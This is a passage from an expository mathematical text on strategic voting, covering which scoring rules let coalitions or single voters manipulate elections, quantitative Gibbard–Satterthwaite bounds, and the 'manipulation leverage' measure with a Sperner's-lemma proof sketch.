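sₖ + sₘ₋ₖ₊₁ ≤ s₁ + sₘ for every place *k*.

The left side is the score that a rival in place *k* on the opponent's ballot gets from the two ballots, and the right side is the lowest score *x* gets. Durand's thesis gives the second index as *m*−*k*+2, but that version would wrongly include 2-approval with four alternatives.

With three alternatives, the condition is that second place earns no more than the average of first and last place. A rule that gives more to second place fails once the electorate is large enough. Suppose nearly half of the voters rank *x* last. Even if all the others rank it first, its average score per ballot is barely above the midpoint of s₁ and s₃, while the average over all three alternatives is further above it. So *x* scores below average and can't win. The same reasoning excludes any rule, for any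 *m*, in which the average score over all places is above the midpoint of the first-place and last-place scores.

For *k*-approval, counting points gives exact conditions. Let α voters oppose *x* and β support it, with β > α. In the worst case the opponents give all their *k*α points to the *m*−1 rivals. The supporters give *x* its β points but must also give (*k*−1)β points to rivals. For *x* to win outright, no rival may have more than β−1 points, so the criterion requires

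(*m*−1)(β−1) ≥ *k*α + (*k*−1)β.

The smallest possible majority is the hardest case. It leads to these results when the tie-breaking order may favour any alternative:

| Rule | Can an informed majority always elect its choice? |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda count | yes, for all *m* and *n* |
| *k*-approval, 2 ≤ *k* < *m*/2 | yes if *n* is even; if *n* is odd, only when *n* ≥ 1 + 2(*k*−1)/(*m*−2*k*) |
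| *k*-approval, *k* = *m*/2, *m* ≥ 4 | only if *n* is even |
| *k*-approval, *k* > *m*/2, including veto with *m* ≥ 3 | no, once *n* ≥ 3 |

The criterion is easier to meet when *n* is even, because the smallest majority then outnumbers its opponents by two instead of one. With seven alternatives, 3-approval meets the criterion for five voters but not for three. With a hundred alternatives, 10-approval meets it for three or more voters, whereas 49-approval needs at least 49 voters when the number of voters is odd.

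At a balanced cycle, far more than half of the voters prefer the same other alternative to the winner. Every positional scoring rule except veto can be manipulated there, even if it fails the criterion.

### Electing the Condorcet winner first

Any voting rule can be modified to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and apply the original rule otherwise. Durand calls this change Condorcification. The economist Duncan Black proposed it for the Borda count in 1958. Durand proves that if the original rule meets the criterion, coalitions can manipulate the modified rule only at profiles where some coalition can also manipulate the original.

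The proof takes a profile at which no coalition can manipulate the original rule:

1. By the majority argument, no majority prefers any alternative to the honest winner *w*. No other alternative can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so the modified rule also elects *w*.
2. Suppose a coalition could now make the modified rule elect *x*. As under majority rule, its members already count for *x* against *w*, so their misreports can't give *x* a majority over *w*.
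3. *x* is therefore not the Condorcet winner after the misreports. It must have won under the original rule, so the coalition could have manipulated that rule too, which contradicts the assumption.

The improvement can be strict. Suppose three voters hold *abc* and two hold *bac*. The Borda count gives *a* 8 points and *b* 7, so *a* wins. If the two *bac* voters report *bca*, *b* wins by 7 points to 6. They gain by misreporting even though there is no cycle and the sincere ballots elect the Condorcet winner. With the preliminary check, *a* wins whatever these two voters report, because the other three rank it first.

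In Durand's terms, *a* is a resistant Condorcet winner, meaning that for every pair of other alternatives, a majority ranks *a* above both. A coalition that wants *d* instead of *a* can try to make *a* lose to some third alternative *e*. But a majority ranks *a* above both *d* and *e*, and none of those voters belongs to the coalition, so *a* still beats *e*. Among scoring rules for three or more alternatives, only plurality with three or four alternatives always elects a resistant Condorcet winner. For any other scoring rule that meets the criterion for all *n*, the check removes some manipulable profiles and adds none.

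When an honest Condorcet winner exists, a coalition can't gain under the modified rule by replacing it with another Condorcet winner, for the reason in step 2. It has to misreport so that there is no Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, every successful manipulation of the modified rule therefore involves a cycle, either in the honest preferences or in the reported ones. This isn't true of the ordinary Borda count, where the *bac* voters changed the result without creating a cycle.

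The theorem compares what coalitions can do, so the check may still give a single voter new ways to manipulate. Peters (2017), in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox*, shows that with four or more alternatives, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has profiles, for large enough electorates, at which a voter gains by reversing her ranking. This can't happen under a scoring rule. A voter who prefers *x* to *w* gives *x* at least as many points as *w* on her honest ballot and at most as many on the reversed one, so reversing can't help *x* overtake *w*. Peters's result is consistent with the theorem because wherever a reversal works under the modified Borda count, some coalition could already have manipulated the ordinary Borda count.

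### From a cycle to a single manipulator

A majority may be a very large coalition, and a single voter often can't change the result of an unbalanced cycle. For example, under the Borda count, *e* leads by 30 points in the 530-voter electorate, and one ballot can change the difference between two alternatives by at most 3 points. But for any rule with s₁ > s₂, such a cycle still implies that a single voter can manipulate at some profile reachable from it.

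If every voter ranks *w* and *x* in the top two places, each voter gives s₁ to one and s₂ to the other, and no other alternative gets more than s₂ from anyone. If s₁ > s₂, the one that more voters prefer therefore wins outright. If s₁ = s₂, as under veto or 2-approval, the two tie, and the tie-breaking order decides between them and any other alternative with the same score.

Start at a profile where *w* wins although a majority prefers *x*. Go through the voters one at a time. On each ballot, move *w* and *x* to the top two places, keeping their order relative to each other and the order of the remaining alternatives. At the end *x* wins, so at some step the winner must change from *w* to something else. Call the voter at that step Ann, and let *t* be the new winner. There are three possibilities:

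- If *t* is *x* and Ann prefers *x* to *w*, she gains at the profile before the step by reporting her new ballot.
- If *t* is *x* and Ann prefers *w* to *x*, consider the profile after the step and treat her new ballot as her honest ranking. She gains by reporting the old one, because that elects *w*.
- If *t* is a third alternative, her new ballot ranks both *w* and *x* above *t*. At the profile after the step, she again gains by reporting the old ballot.

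In each case, a voter whose true ranking is one of the two ballots gains by submitting the other. The path contains at most *n*+1 profiles, and a single voter can manipulate at one or more of them.

In the 530-voter electorate, let *w* be *e* and *x* be *d*, which 400 voters prefer to *e*. We first change the ballots of the 130 *eabcd* voters to *edabc*, one at a time. Each change gives *d* 3 more points and leaves *e* at 1,120. After 39 changes, *d* has 1,117 points and *e* still wins. The 40th change ties them at 1,120, and *d* wins the alphabetical tie-break. If the ballots at this point are the voters' true rankings, the 40th voter can gain by reporting *eabcd* instead of *edabc*, because *d* then falls to 1,117 and *e*, her favourite, wins.

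The majorities at that profile still form a cycle, but whether they do depends on the order in which the voters change. If the 130 *eabcd* voters go last, the winner changes only when *e* and *d* have 1,720 points each. By then 400 of the 530 voters rank *d* first, so *d* is the Condorcet winner. The cycle therefore guarantees that a single voter can manipulate somewhere along the path, but perhaps only at a profile without a cycle.

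The path also connects cycles to Maskin monotonicity, which the rule violates here because *w* loses even though no new alternative moves above it on any ballot. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) credits Muller and Satterthwaite (1977) with the general result that a rule under which every alternative can win is strategy-proof exactly when it is monotonic and always elects an alternative that everyone ranks first. Changing one ballot at a time is also a standard way to prove the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) uses it for nearly every step of a short proof.

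### How common are the manipulable profiles?

Each cycle leads to a manipulable profile, but many cycles may lead to the same one. A ballot with *w* and *x* on top could have come from *m*(*m*−1)/2 rankings, depending on where the two were before. With three alternatives, up to 3ⁿ starting profiles could therefore lead to the same manipulable profile. Dividing the number of cycles by 3ⁿ would give a guarantee that shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

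*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) avoids this loss. It assumes impartial culture, under which all rankings are equally likely, and draws both a profile and a false ballot at random. A voter's manipulation power is the probability that this false ballot benefits her. Let *S* be the sum of the voters' manipulation powers, and let ε be the share of profiles whose result would have to change for the rule to become a dictatorship or have only two possible winners. The paper proves that *S* is at least a constant times ε⁶, or a constant times ε² if the rule is neutral.

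Their proof has three steps:

1. Fix how every voter ranks *a* against *b*, and vary only the position of *c*. If a voter lowers *c* and the winner changes from *a* to something else, one of her two ballots is a profitable lie for a voter with the other, as on the path above. When *S* is small, the position of *c* therefore rarely decides whether *a* or *b* wins. A correlation inequality from probability theory prevents the exponential loss.
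2. Define a new way of comparing *a* with *b*. Look at all profiles with the same individual preferences between the two, and put *a* ahead if it wins the election more often than *b*. If *S* is small, these comparisons almost never form a circle.
3. Apply a numerical version of Arrow's theorem. Comparisons that depend only on the voters' preferences between the two alternatives, and almost never form a circle, must come close to a dictatorship or to always putting one fixed alternative at the top or bottom.

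For plurality or the Borda count, the comparison in the second step is ordinary majority voting, except in very close cases where the tie-breaking order can matter. The frequency of Condorcet cycles therefore gives a direct lower bound on manipulation. The first two steps imply that the probability of a cycle is at most 3√(6*S*). Mossel calculates that this probability is about 8.8% in large random electorates with three alternatives, so *S* must be at least about 0.00014. With 1,001 voters, a random false ballot from a random voter then has at least about a one-in-seven-million chance of succeeding.

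This guarantee is low, but higher than the general ones. The constant in front of ε⁶ is so small that Friedgut and colleagues recommend another bound for some electorates, about ε⁶/(10⁸*n*⁶), which is at most 10⁻²⁰ with 100 voters.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more alternatives for neutral rules. They treat profiles as points and connect two points if they differ in one ballot. Many connections join a profile where *a* wins to one where *b* wins, and many others join a profile where *c* wins to one where *d* wins. The proof draws paths from the first kind of connection to the second. Each path must pass a place where profiles with at least three different winners meet, and applying the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to the few ballots that vary there gives a manipulable profile. Most of the proof shows that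 not too many paths share the same manipulable profile. The voter can manipulate by reordering only four neighbouring alternatives on her ballot.

Assuming neutrality excludes scoring rules that break ties by a fixed order. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes that assumption and proves a bound for every rule with three or more alternatives.

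The table gives both lower bounds on the share of profiles that a single voter can manipulate. The numerical columns use ε = 1, which is more than any rule can reach, so the true guarantees are even lower.

| Result | Lower bound | 100 voters, 4 alternatives | 10,000 voters, 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues, neutral rules | ε²/(10⁴*n*³*m*³⁰) | 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Mossel and Rácz, all rules | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*m*¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻²⁷³ | 10⁻⁴⁷³ |

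With 100 voters and four alternatives there are 24¹⁰⁰ profiles, or about 10¹³⁸, so a single profile is a much larger share of them than the general bound of 10⁻²⁷³. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already guarantees one manipulable profile, and with four alternatives the general bound guarantees more than one only when there are over 200 voters. Mossel and Rácz state that their bounds are not tight and that they aimed only for a polynomial, a form that matters for very large *n* and *m*.

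Some decline with *n* is unavoidable. Under plurality, a single voter matters only when the leading scores are tied or nearly tied, and Friedgut and colleagues note that at most on the order of 1/√*n* of all profiles are like this. The decline with *m* may come only from the method of proof, and Isaksson and colleagues say they don't know whether any such decline is necessary.

Xia and Conitzer proved that, for any positional scoring rule with a fixed number of alternatives *m*, a random misreport succeeds with probability at least *c*/*n* for some constant *c* > 0. They don't specify how *c* depends on *m*, so their bound doesn't show whether adding alternatives makes scoring rules easier or harder to manipulate.

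All these results assume impartial culture. None could hold for every distribution of preferences because, as Friedgut and colleagues point out, a distribution could produce only profiles at which nobody can manipulate.

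## How many honest votes is one misreport worth?

The bounds on how often voters can manipulate depend on a probability model of the electorate, but Berker and colleagues measure manipulability without one. They count how many honest votes with a voter's true ranking it takes to match her best misreport. The higher the count, the more powerful misreporting is under that voting rule.

In the five-voter Borda cycle, for example, one more honest *bcdea* ballot is worth more to the *bcdea* voter than a misreport, because the extra ballot elects her favourite, while the best she can get by misreporting is her second choice.

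### Manipulation leverage

The manipulation leverage of a rule with *n* voters is the smallest number *k* such that, in every profile, adding *k* or more copies of any voter's honest ballot gives her a winner she likes at least as much as any she could have elected by misreporting in the original profile. If no such *k* exists, the leverage is infinite. A leverage of zero means that no single voter can manipulate. When a rule can produce ties, Berker and colleagues break them in the order that gives the highest leverage.

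The condition includes the words "*k* or more" because extra honest votes can hurt a voter under some rules. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, is one such rule. In an example with 27 voters, one voter can elect her third choice by misreporting. Two to six extra copies of her honest ballot elect her second choice, but eight to eighteen elect her last choice, and only larger numbers elect her favourite. Extra honest votes never hurt a voter under a scoring rule, because each copy gives an alternative at least as many points as any she likes less.

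A ranking shows that a voter prefers *b* to *c* but not by how much, so we can't use it to measure her gain when *b* replaces *c*. The definition also avoids this problem, because the number of honest votes that would do as well depends only on rankings. Berker and colleagues took the approach from auction theory. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed in 1996 that, under standard assumptions, a seller who attracts one more bidder to a simple auction earns at least as much as one who designs the best possible auction for the existing bidders.

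Voters face this choice in some elections. A shareholder can buy more shares, and a campaigner can drive like-minded neighbours to the polls. Party leaders who ask their supporters to misreport face the reverse choice, because some supporters may refuse and leave. Australian parties have lost support this way after handing out tactical voting instructions.

### Plurality and the Borda count

Under plurality, the leverage is (*n*−1)/2, rounded up. Suppose that among 101 voters, one has the ranking *abc*, 50 rank *b* first and 50 rank *c* first, and that ties are broken in the order *c*, *b*, *a*. If everyone votes honestly, *c* wins. The *abc* voter can elect *b* by ranking it first, which gives *b* 51 votes. Extra honest votes from this voter would go to *a*, which starts with one vote and needs 51 to beat *c*, so matching the misreport takes 50 extra votes.

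Under plurality, no profile requires more than (*n*−1)/2 extra honest votes, rounded up. A voter can replace the winner *c* with *b* only if *b* is at most one vote behind. Her first choice is neither of them, so *c* has at most half of the votes. Adding those extra votes gives her favourite more than *n*/2 votes, so it wins.

Under the Borda count, the leverage is *m*−2, however many voters there are. The worst case is an electorate split almost evenly between two leading alternatives. With five alternatives and ten voters, the ballots are 1 *abcde*, 1 *bedca*, 4 *bacde* and 4 *abedc*, with alphabetical tie-breaking. The *abcde* voter can misreport by moving *b* to the bottom:

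| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 32 | 35 | 11 | 11 | 11 | *b* |
| She reports *acdeb* | 32 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 12 | *a* |
| One extra honest *abcde* ballot | 36 | 38 | 13 | 12 | 11 | *b* |
| Two extra | 40 | 41 | 15 | 13 | 11 | *b* |
| Three extra | 44 | 44 | 17 | 14 | 11 | *a* |

Her misreport closes the whole three-point gap, while each honest ballot closes only one point. The result would be the same with 4,000 voters in each camp instead of four, because the camps cancel each other out in the contest between *a* and *b*. With *m* alternatives, the *bedca* voter's counterpart puts *b* ahead by *m*−1 points and the manipulator's honest ballot puts *a* ahead by one, so *b* leads by *m*−2.

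Adding *m*−2 copies of a voter's honest ballot always gives her a result at least as good as a misreport would. Suppose a misreport changes the winner from *y* to *x*, which she prefers. It can shift the score difference between them by at most *m*−2 points, so *x* was at most *m*−2 points behind *y*, the honest winner, and no further behind any other alternative. Each extra honest ballot gives *x* at least one point more than any alternative she likes less, so after *m*−2 of them none of those alternatives is ahead of *x*. If some are tied with *x*, the fixed tie-breaking order prevents a worse result than the misreport gave.

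### Other scoring rules

The same reasoning gives a formula for other rules. With points again scaled to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, let *g* = sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁ be the gap between two neighbouring places. A voter at that gap has a swing of 1−*g*, and each honest copy of her ballot closes the difference by *g*, so the number of copies that one misreport can be worth is

(1 − *g*)/*g* = 1/*g* − 1.

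Every gap in the Borda count is 1/(*m*−1), so its leverage is *m*−2. A small gap gives high leverage. With three alternatives, the vectors (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) each have a gap of one tenth, and their leverage is 9 in any even electorate of at least 18 voters, compared with 1 for the Borda count.

For a gap below first place, the formula can overstate the number of honest votes needed, because the extra ballots also help alternatives that the voter likes more than *x*, and one of these may overtake *y* first. Under plurality, for example, second and third place earn the same, so extra *abc* ballots never help *b* catch *c*. They eventually make *a* win, but the number needed can grow with the electorate. If every place earns fewer points than the one above it, the formula gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on *n*, so the Borda count isn't the only rule whose leverage stays bounded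 as the electorate grows.

If first and second place earn the same points, the leverage is infinite. Suppose all voters rank *a* first and *b* second, with the same order below, and ties go to *b* first, then *a*. The two tie, so *b* wins. One voter can elect *a* by ranking *b* last, but no number of extra honest ballots can, since each gives *a* and *b* equal points. This happens under veto with three or more alternatives and under *k*-approval for any *k* of at least two. Berker and colleagues prove that the leverage is finite for every scoring rule that gives more points to first place than to second.

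The paper also proves that either plurality or the Borda count always has the lowest leverage of all scoring rules, at least when *n* is divisible by 4. Any other rule has some gap smaller than the Borda count's 1/(*m*−1). A voter at that gap can need more than *m*−2 honest votes to match a misreport, unless an alternative she likes better wins first. For that case, the paper constructs profiles where she needs at least as many honest votes as under plurality. When the first two places earn nearly equal points and the electorate is small, a different construction shows that the leverage exceeds *n*/2.

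| Alternatives | Voters | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 98 |

The Borda count does better with many voters and few alternatives, and plurality does better with few voters and many alternatives. Berker and colleagues show that if every alternative can win under an anonymous rule, no limit below *m*−2 holds for that rule at all electorate sizes.

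### These results don't need a cycle

The ten-voter Borda election has no Condorcet cycle. Five voters prefer *a* to *b* and five prefer *b* to *a*. At least nine of the ten prefer each of these two to *c*, *d* and *e*, and the comparisons among *c*, *d* and *e* are all tied. Adding one *abcde* ballot makes *a* the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count still elects *b* until three such ballots have been added.

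Adding fifty voters, ten with each cyclic permutation of *abcde*, creates a Condorcet cycle in which majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d*, *d* to *e* and *e* to *a*. The new voters give every alternative 100 points, so the *abcde* voter faces the same three-point gap as before, and her misreport is still worth three honest votes.

In a perfectly balanced cycle, a misreport is never worth more than one honest vote, because all the scores are tied and one extra honest ballot elects the voter's favourite under every scoring rule that gives more points to first place than to second. Misreports are worth most when the contest is between two alternatives that get nearly the same number of points from the voter's honest ballot, which can happen in any electorate with a close race.

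Under veto, leverage has little to do with cycles. No coalition can manipulate the rule at a balanced cycle, and veto's infinite leverage comes from an electorate where everyone agrees.

Like Conitzer and Walsh's three-voter election, the plurality example works with or without a cycle. The *abc* voter's misreport elects *b* in each of these cases:

| The 50 voters for *b* | The 50 voters for *c* | Majorities |
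|---|---|---|
| *bca* | *cab* | cycle |
| *bac* | *cab* | *a* is the Condorcet winner |
| *bca* | *cba* | *b* is the Condorcet winner |

Manipulation is possible even when a majority ranks the same alternative first. In the earlier Borda election with three *abc* voters and two *bac* voters, the two *bac* voters can elect *b* instead of *a* by misreporting. Two additional honest *bac* voters would also elect *b*, by 11 points to 10. Each misreport here is worth exactly one honest vote, as the formula predicts for three alternatives.

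Cycles do matter in a game that Berker and colleagues add to the model. Each voter chooses between casting one false ballot and casting her honest ballot with *k* extra copies. Under the Borda count, honesty is a best choice whatever the others do if *k* is at least *m*−2. Under plurality, no value of *k* makes honest voting stable. For example, suppose three voters have the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and ties are broken alphabetically. If all three vote honestly, each alternative gets *k*+1 votes and *a* wins. The *bca* voter can instead cast the single false ballot *cab*, which elects *c*, her second choice, by *k*+2 votes to *k*+1. Raising *k* enlarges the electorate, so the number of honest votes needed to match a misreport grows too.

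### Why other studies call the Borda count highly manipulable

Many earlier studies conclude that the Borda count is one of the easiest rules to manipulate. Smith's *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions* (1999) calculated four measures for small elections and found the Borda count especially manipulable when the manipulator knows all the other ballots. James Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* used three ways of simulating voters to estimate how often no coalition could gain by misreporting. Borda was among the most vulnerable of the eight rules, and instant runoff was the least vulnerable.

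Durand studies coalitions in a model where a share of the voters have one common ranking and the rest vote at random. If the share is below a threshold, some coalition can almost always manipulate a large election, and above it a coalition almost never can. With five alternatives, the threshold is 23% under plurality and 50% under the Borda count. Under veto, no share below 100% is enough to prevent manipulation. With a few exceptions, the model's ordering of voting rules by resistance to manipulation closely matched their ordering in film ratings from Netflix and political elections collected by FairVote.

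These studies mostly count how often manipulation is possible, whereas leverage measures how much more a misreport can achieve than honest votes. If ties go the manipulator's way, a frequency study counts the five-voter Borda election and the 101-voter plurality election as one manipulable profile each, but the misreport is worth one honest vote in the Borda election and fifty in the plurality election. A rule can therefore be manipulable in many profiles and still have low leverage.

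Leverage doesn't measure how often voters want to misreport. It is set by the worst profile, which may be very rare, and voters may often want to misreport even when the leverage is 1. Extra honest votes are also only hypothetical when everyone has one vote and turnout is already complete. Berker and colleagues suggest calculating the average leverage for realistic electorates to account for both leverage and frequency.

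The frequency studies don't all agree, because how often manipulation succeeds depends on the distribution of voters' rankings and the size of the coalition. Pritchard and Wilson find that with three alternatives and all rankings equally likely, coalitions of at least 2√*n* voters (200 out of 10,000) can usually manipulate both plurality and the Borda count. Coalitions smaller than a quarter of √*n* (25 out of 10,000) succeed less often under the Borda count than under plurality or veto.

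A voter's gain also depends on what she knows. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks received only partial information, such as the number of first places for each candidate or the majority margins. They learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably but had little success with instant runoff, although a voter with full information can profit from manipulating that rule. To measure profit, the researchers had to assign each voter numerical utilities and assume a distribution of preferences. Calculating leverage requires neither, but leverage doesn't measure how easy a misreport is to find.

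### Groups of manipulators

Berker and colleagues also define leverage for groups. They compare a group's joint misreport with adding *k* copies of every member's honest ballot, where *k* must be large enough that at least one member is always as happy with the copies as with the misreport. The results for single voters don't carry over in general, because members who agree on one change may disagree about everything else, so their honest ballots can cancel out.

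Under a scoring rule, the leverage of a group can be infinite even when the leverage for one voter is finite. Suppose the vector is (2, 1, 1, 0), the ballots are *abcd*, *dbca*, *bcad* and *cbda*, and the tie-breaking order starts with *c*. Alternatives *b* and *c* tie at 5 points, *a* and *d* have 3, and *c* wins. The *abcd* and *dbca* voters both prefer *b* to *c*. If they report *abdc* and *dbac*, *b* wins with 5 points to 4 for *a* and *d* and 3 for *c*. But adding one honest copy of each of their original ballots gives every alternative 2 more points, so *c* still wins however many pairs of copies we add. This example has no Condorcet cycle, and *b* is the Condorcet winner.

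Berker and colleagues prove a similar result for Copeland's method, which elects the alternative that wins the most majority comparisons. Its leverage is at most *n*−1 for a single voter, because that many copies of her honest vote give her favourite a majority of first places. For groups, the leverage is infinite with five or more alternatives and any odd number of voters from 13 up. In their example, two voters prefer *b* to the winner *a* but disagree about every other pair among the five leading alternatives. A majority already prefers *b* to *a*, so more copies of their honest votes only widen *b*'s margin over *a*. If both voters instead rank *b* first, it beats every other alternative and wins.

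## Why must a voter's advantage grow with the number of alternatives?

Under the Borda count with *m* alternatives, one misreport can be worth as many as *m*−2 honest votes, so the advantage of lying, called manipulation leverage, grows with the number of alternatives. The February 2026 version of the paper by Berker and colleagues left open whether another rule could do better in large electorates. The November version proves that if a rule treats all voters alike and allows any alternative to win, its leverage cannot stay below *m*−2 at every electorate size, so the Borda count attains the lowest possible bound.

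The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already rules out *K* = 0. With three alternatives, the new theorem adds nothing, since its lower bound of *m*−2 is 1, but with ten alternatives it also rules out every value from 1 to 7.

Both conditions matter. A dictatorship has a leverage of zero, as does a rule that holds a majority vote between two fixed alternatives and ignores the rest. A rule that applies the Borda count to three fixed alternatives and ignores the rest has a leverage of 1, even if the ballot lists a hundred alternatives.

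Berker and colleagues found the proof through repeated interactions with GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and then rewrote it substantially. In the proof, they represent the rule as a geometric object and study its shape where all the alternatives are on the verge of winning.

### From whole voters to fractions

If the leverage is at most *K*, then *K*+1 honest ballots (a voter's own and *K* copies) serve her at least as well as any single false ballot, whatever ballots the other voters cast.

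It follows that a large enough unanimous electorate always gets its favourite. Suppose *K* is 2 and *d* wins in some profile with 20 voters. If we replace each ballot in turn with three copies of *dabc*, each replacement gives the *dabc* voters a result at least as good as before. Since *d* is their favourite, *d* keeps winning until all 60 ballots are *dabc*. The proof uses the assumption that every alternative can win here, to guarantee a starting profile in which *d* wins.

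The later steps need ballot weights that can vary smoothly, so the proof extends the rule to fractions of voters. Half a voter for *abc* and a third of a voter for *bca* become three voters and two voters if we multiply by 6. The proof multiplies by larger and larger factorials, which eventually clear every denominator. The rule need not elect the same winner at every multiple, but there are only *m* possible winners, so at least one recurs infinitely often. The fractional profiles can be put in a list. The proof goes down this list, at each step keeping infinitely many factorials that give the current profile the same winner. It can then choose a sequence of factorials along which every profile's winner eventually stops changing, and the extended rule elects that winner.

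The extended rule keeps the exchange rate and, unlike instant runoff, never gives voters a worse result when more ballots identical to theirs are added. Adding the ballots is equivalent to replacing a tiny part of these voters' existing weight with that same part plus the new ballots. If the part is small enough, the exchange rate guarantees that the voters don't lose from this replacement.

### Which alternatives can win on cyclic ballots

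Now suppose every ballot is a cyclic permutation of one ranking, in any proportions. Only an alternative that tops one of the ballots present can win. Take a mixture of *abc* and *bca* ballots, and ask whether *c* could win:

1. Exchange the *abc* ballots for *bca* ballots, with 1/(*K*+1) of their weight.
2. Every ballot is now *bca*, so *b* wins.
3. The *abc* voters prefer *b* to *c*, and their honest ballots must do at least as well for them as the exchanged ones. So *c* can't have won before the exchange.

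The general proof removes one kind of ballot at a time in the same way.

The winner's own ballots must also hold a minimum share of the total weight. By chaining exchanges, some of them through the mirror image of the cycle, Berker and colleagues show that this share is at least

(*m*−2) / ((*K*+1)⁶ + *m* − 2).

For three alternatives and *K* = 1, the general bound is 1/65. This is small, but the proof only needs it to be above zero. The Borda count does much better, because its winner always tops at least 1/*m* of the ballots in such a profile. Veto has no positive bound. If a million voters report *abcd* and one reports *bcda*, the single last place counts against *a*, and *b* beats *c* on the alphabetical tie-break, although only about a millionth of the ballots rank *b* first. Veto has infinite leverage, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

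If *K* were 0, the formula would require the winner to top (*m*−2)/(*m*−1) of the ballots, which is half of them when there are three alternatives. In a balanced cycle each alternative tops only a third, so none could win, and this one profile rules out *K* = 0.

### A triangle with three winning regions

With three alternatives, every mixture of *abc*, *bca* and *cab* corresponds to a point in a triangle. Everyone reports *abc* at corner A, *bca* at corner B and *cab* at corner C. The share of each corner's ballot is proportional to the point's distance from the opposite side. Nobody reports *cab* on side AB, and each ballot has a one-third share at the centre.

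Colouring each point by its winner under the Borda count gives a pinwheel, with one region around each corner. Alternative *a* wins where *abc* has more than a third of the ballots and *bca* has less than a third. Three straight borders run from the centre to the sides, meeting AB a third of the way from A to B, BC a third of the way from B to C, and CA a third of the way from C to A. The borders miss the midpoints of the sides because *abc* voters rank *b* second while *bca* voters rank *a* last, so *b* can beat *a* when 40% of the ballots are *bca* and 60% are *abc*.

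The centre is the balanced cyclic profile, where all three regions meet. A tiny step towards any corner makes that corner's alternative the sole winner. Under a scoring rule, this follows because the scores at the centre are tied. A rule that doesn't use points has no scores, so the proof needs another way to show that such a meeting point exists.

### Sperner's lemma

The argument uses a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. A triangle ABC is divided into small triangles that meet edge to edge, and every corner of the small triangles is labelled *a*, *b* or *c*. *Generalized Rental Harmony* (2019) states the labelling condition in coordinates: a point may have the label of A, B or C only if that corner has a positive weight there. Points on side AB may therefore be labelled *a* or *b* but not *c*. By Sperner's lemma, at least one small triangle then has all three labels.

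*Achieving rental harmony with a secretive roommate* (2017), which applies the lemma to sharing rent, gives a proof that treats each small triangle as a room and each edge with the labels *a* and *b* at its ends as a door. A room has zero, one or two doors, and it has exactly one only if its corners have all three labels.

Along side AB, the labels start with *a* and end with *b*, so they switch an odd number of times. Each switch is a door into the building, so this side has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have none, because one lacks the label *b* and the other lacks *a*. A walk that enters through an outer door and leaves each room by its other door never branches or returns to a room, so it ends either in a room with no second door or back outside. Each walk that ends outside uses two outer doors. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk must end inside, in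 a room with all three labels.

To apply the lemma, we label each point with the alternative that wins there. The labels meet the lemma's condition because an alternative can win only if some ballot in the profile ranks it first. As we divide the triangle more finely, the fully labelled triangles shrink, and some sequence of them converges to a single point. Profiles electing each of *a*, *b* and *c* therefore lie as close to this point as we like. Berker and colleagues call such a point a common junction. The winner's minimum share keeps it away from the sides of the triangle.

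With four alternatives the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and with *m* alternatives it becomes a shape with *m* corners and *m*−1 dimensions. The lemma holds in every dimension.

### From one junction to a whole surface

One junction made of cyclic ballots isn't enough, because voters may report any of the *m*! rankings. The proof therefore gives every other ranking a fixed positive weight, makes the cyclic part large enough to outweigh them, and applies Sperner's lemma again. This gives a junction for each choice of those fixed weights.

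Near a junction, a small excess of cyclic ballots decides the winner. If we remove a little of every ranking and then add a larger amount of *abcd* and *bcda* ballots, only *a* or *b* can win. So each choice of the other weights and the total cyclic weight has only one junction. Suppose there were two, *P* and *Q*, where *P* had more *abcd* ballots and *Q* had more *bcda* ballots. Taking the larger of the two weights for each ranking gives a profile that is *P* with extra *bcda* ballots, so *b* should win near it. But this profile is also *Q* with extra *abcd* ballots, so *a* should win near it, which is a contradiction.

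The same argument shows that the junction can't jump when the other weights change slightly. The junctions therefore form a continuous surface in the space of all profiles. That space has *m*! dimensions, one for the weight of each ranking. The surface has *m*!−*m*+1, which leaves *m*−1 dimensions at right angles to it:

| Alternatives | Rankings | Dimensions of the surface | Dimensions at right angles to it | Lowest possible *K* |
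|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,791 | 9 | 8 |

### A comparison vector for each pair

Under the Borda count, the junctions are the profiles where all scores tie. Alternatives *a* and *b* tie when *a*'s points minus *b*'s points, summed over all ballots, is zero. Listing this difference in points for each of the *m*! rankings gives the comparison vector for *a* and *b*, which is perpendicular to the surface where they tie.

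Other rules may have no points to subtract, so the proof extracts the vectors from the surface. Consider two kinds of trade:

- Replace one ballot of any kind with *K*+1 copies of a ballot that ranks *a* above *b*.
- Replace *K*+1 copies of a ballot that ranks *b* above *a* with one ballot of any kind.

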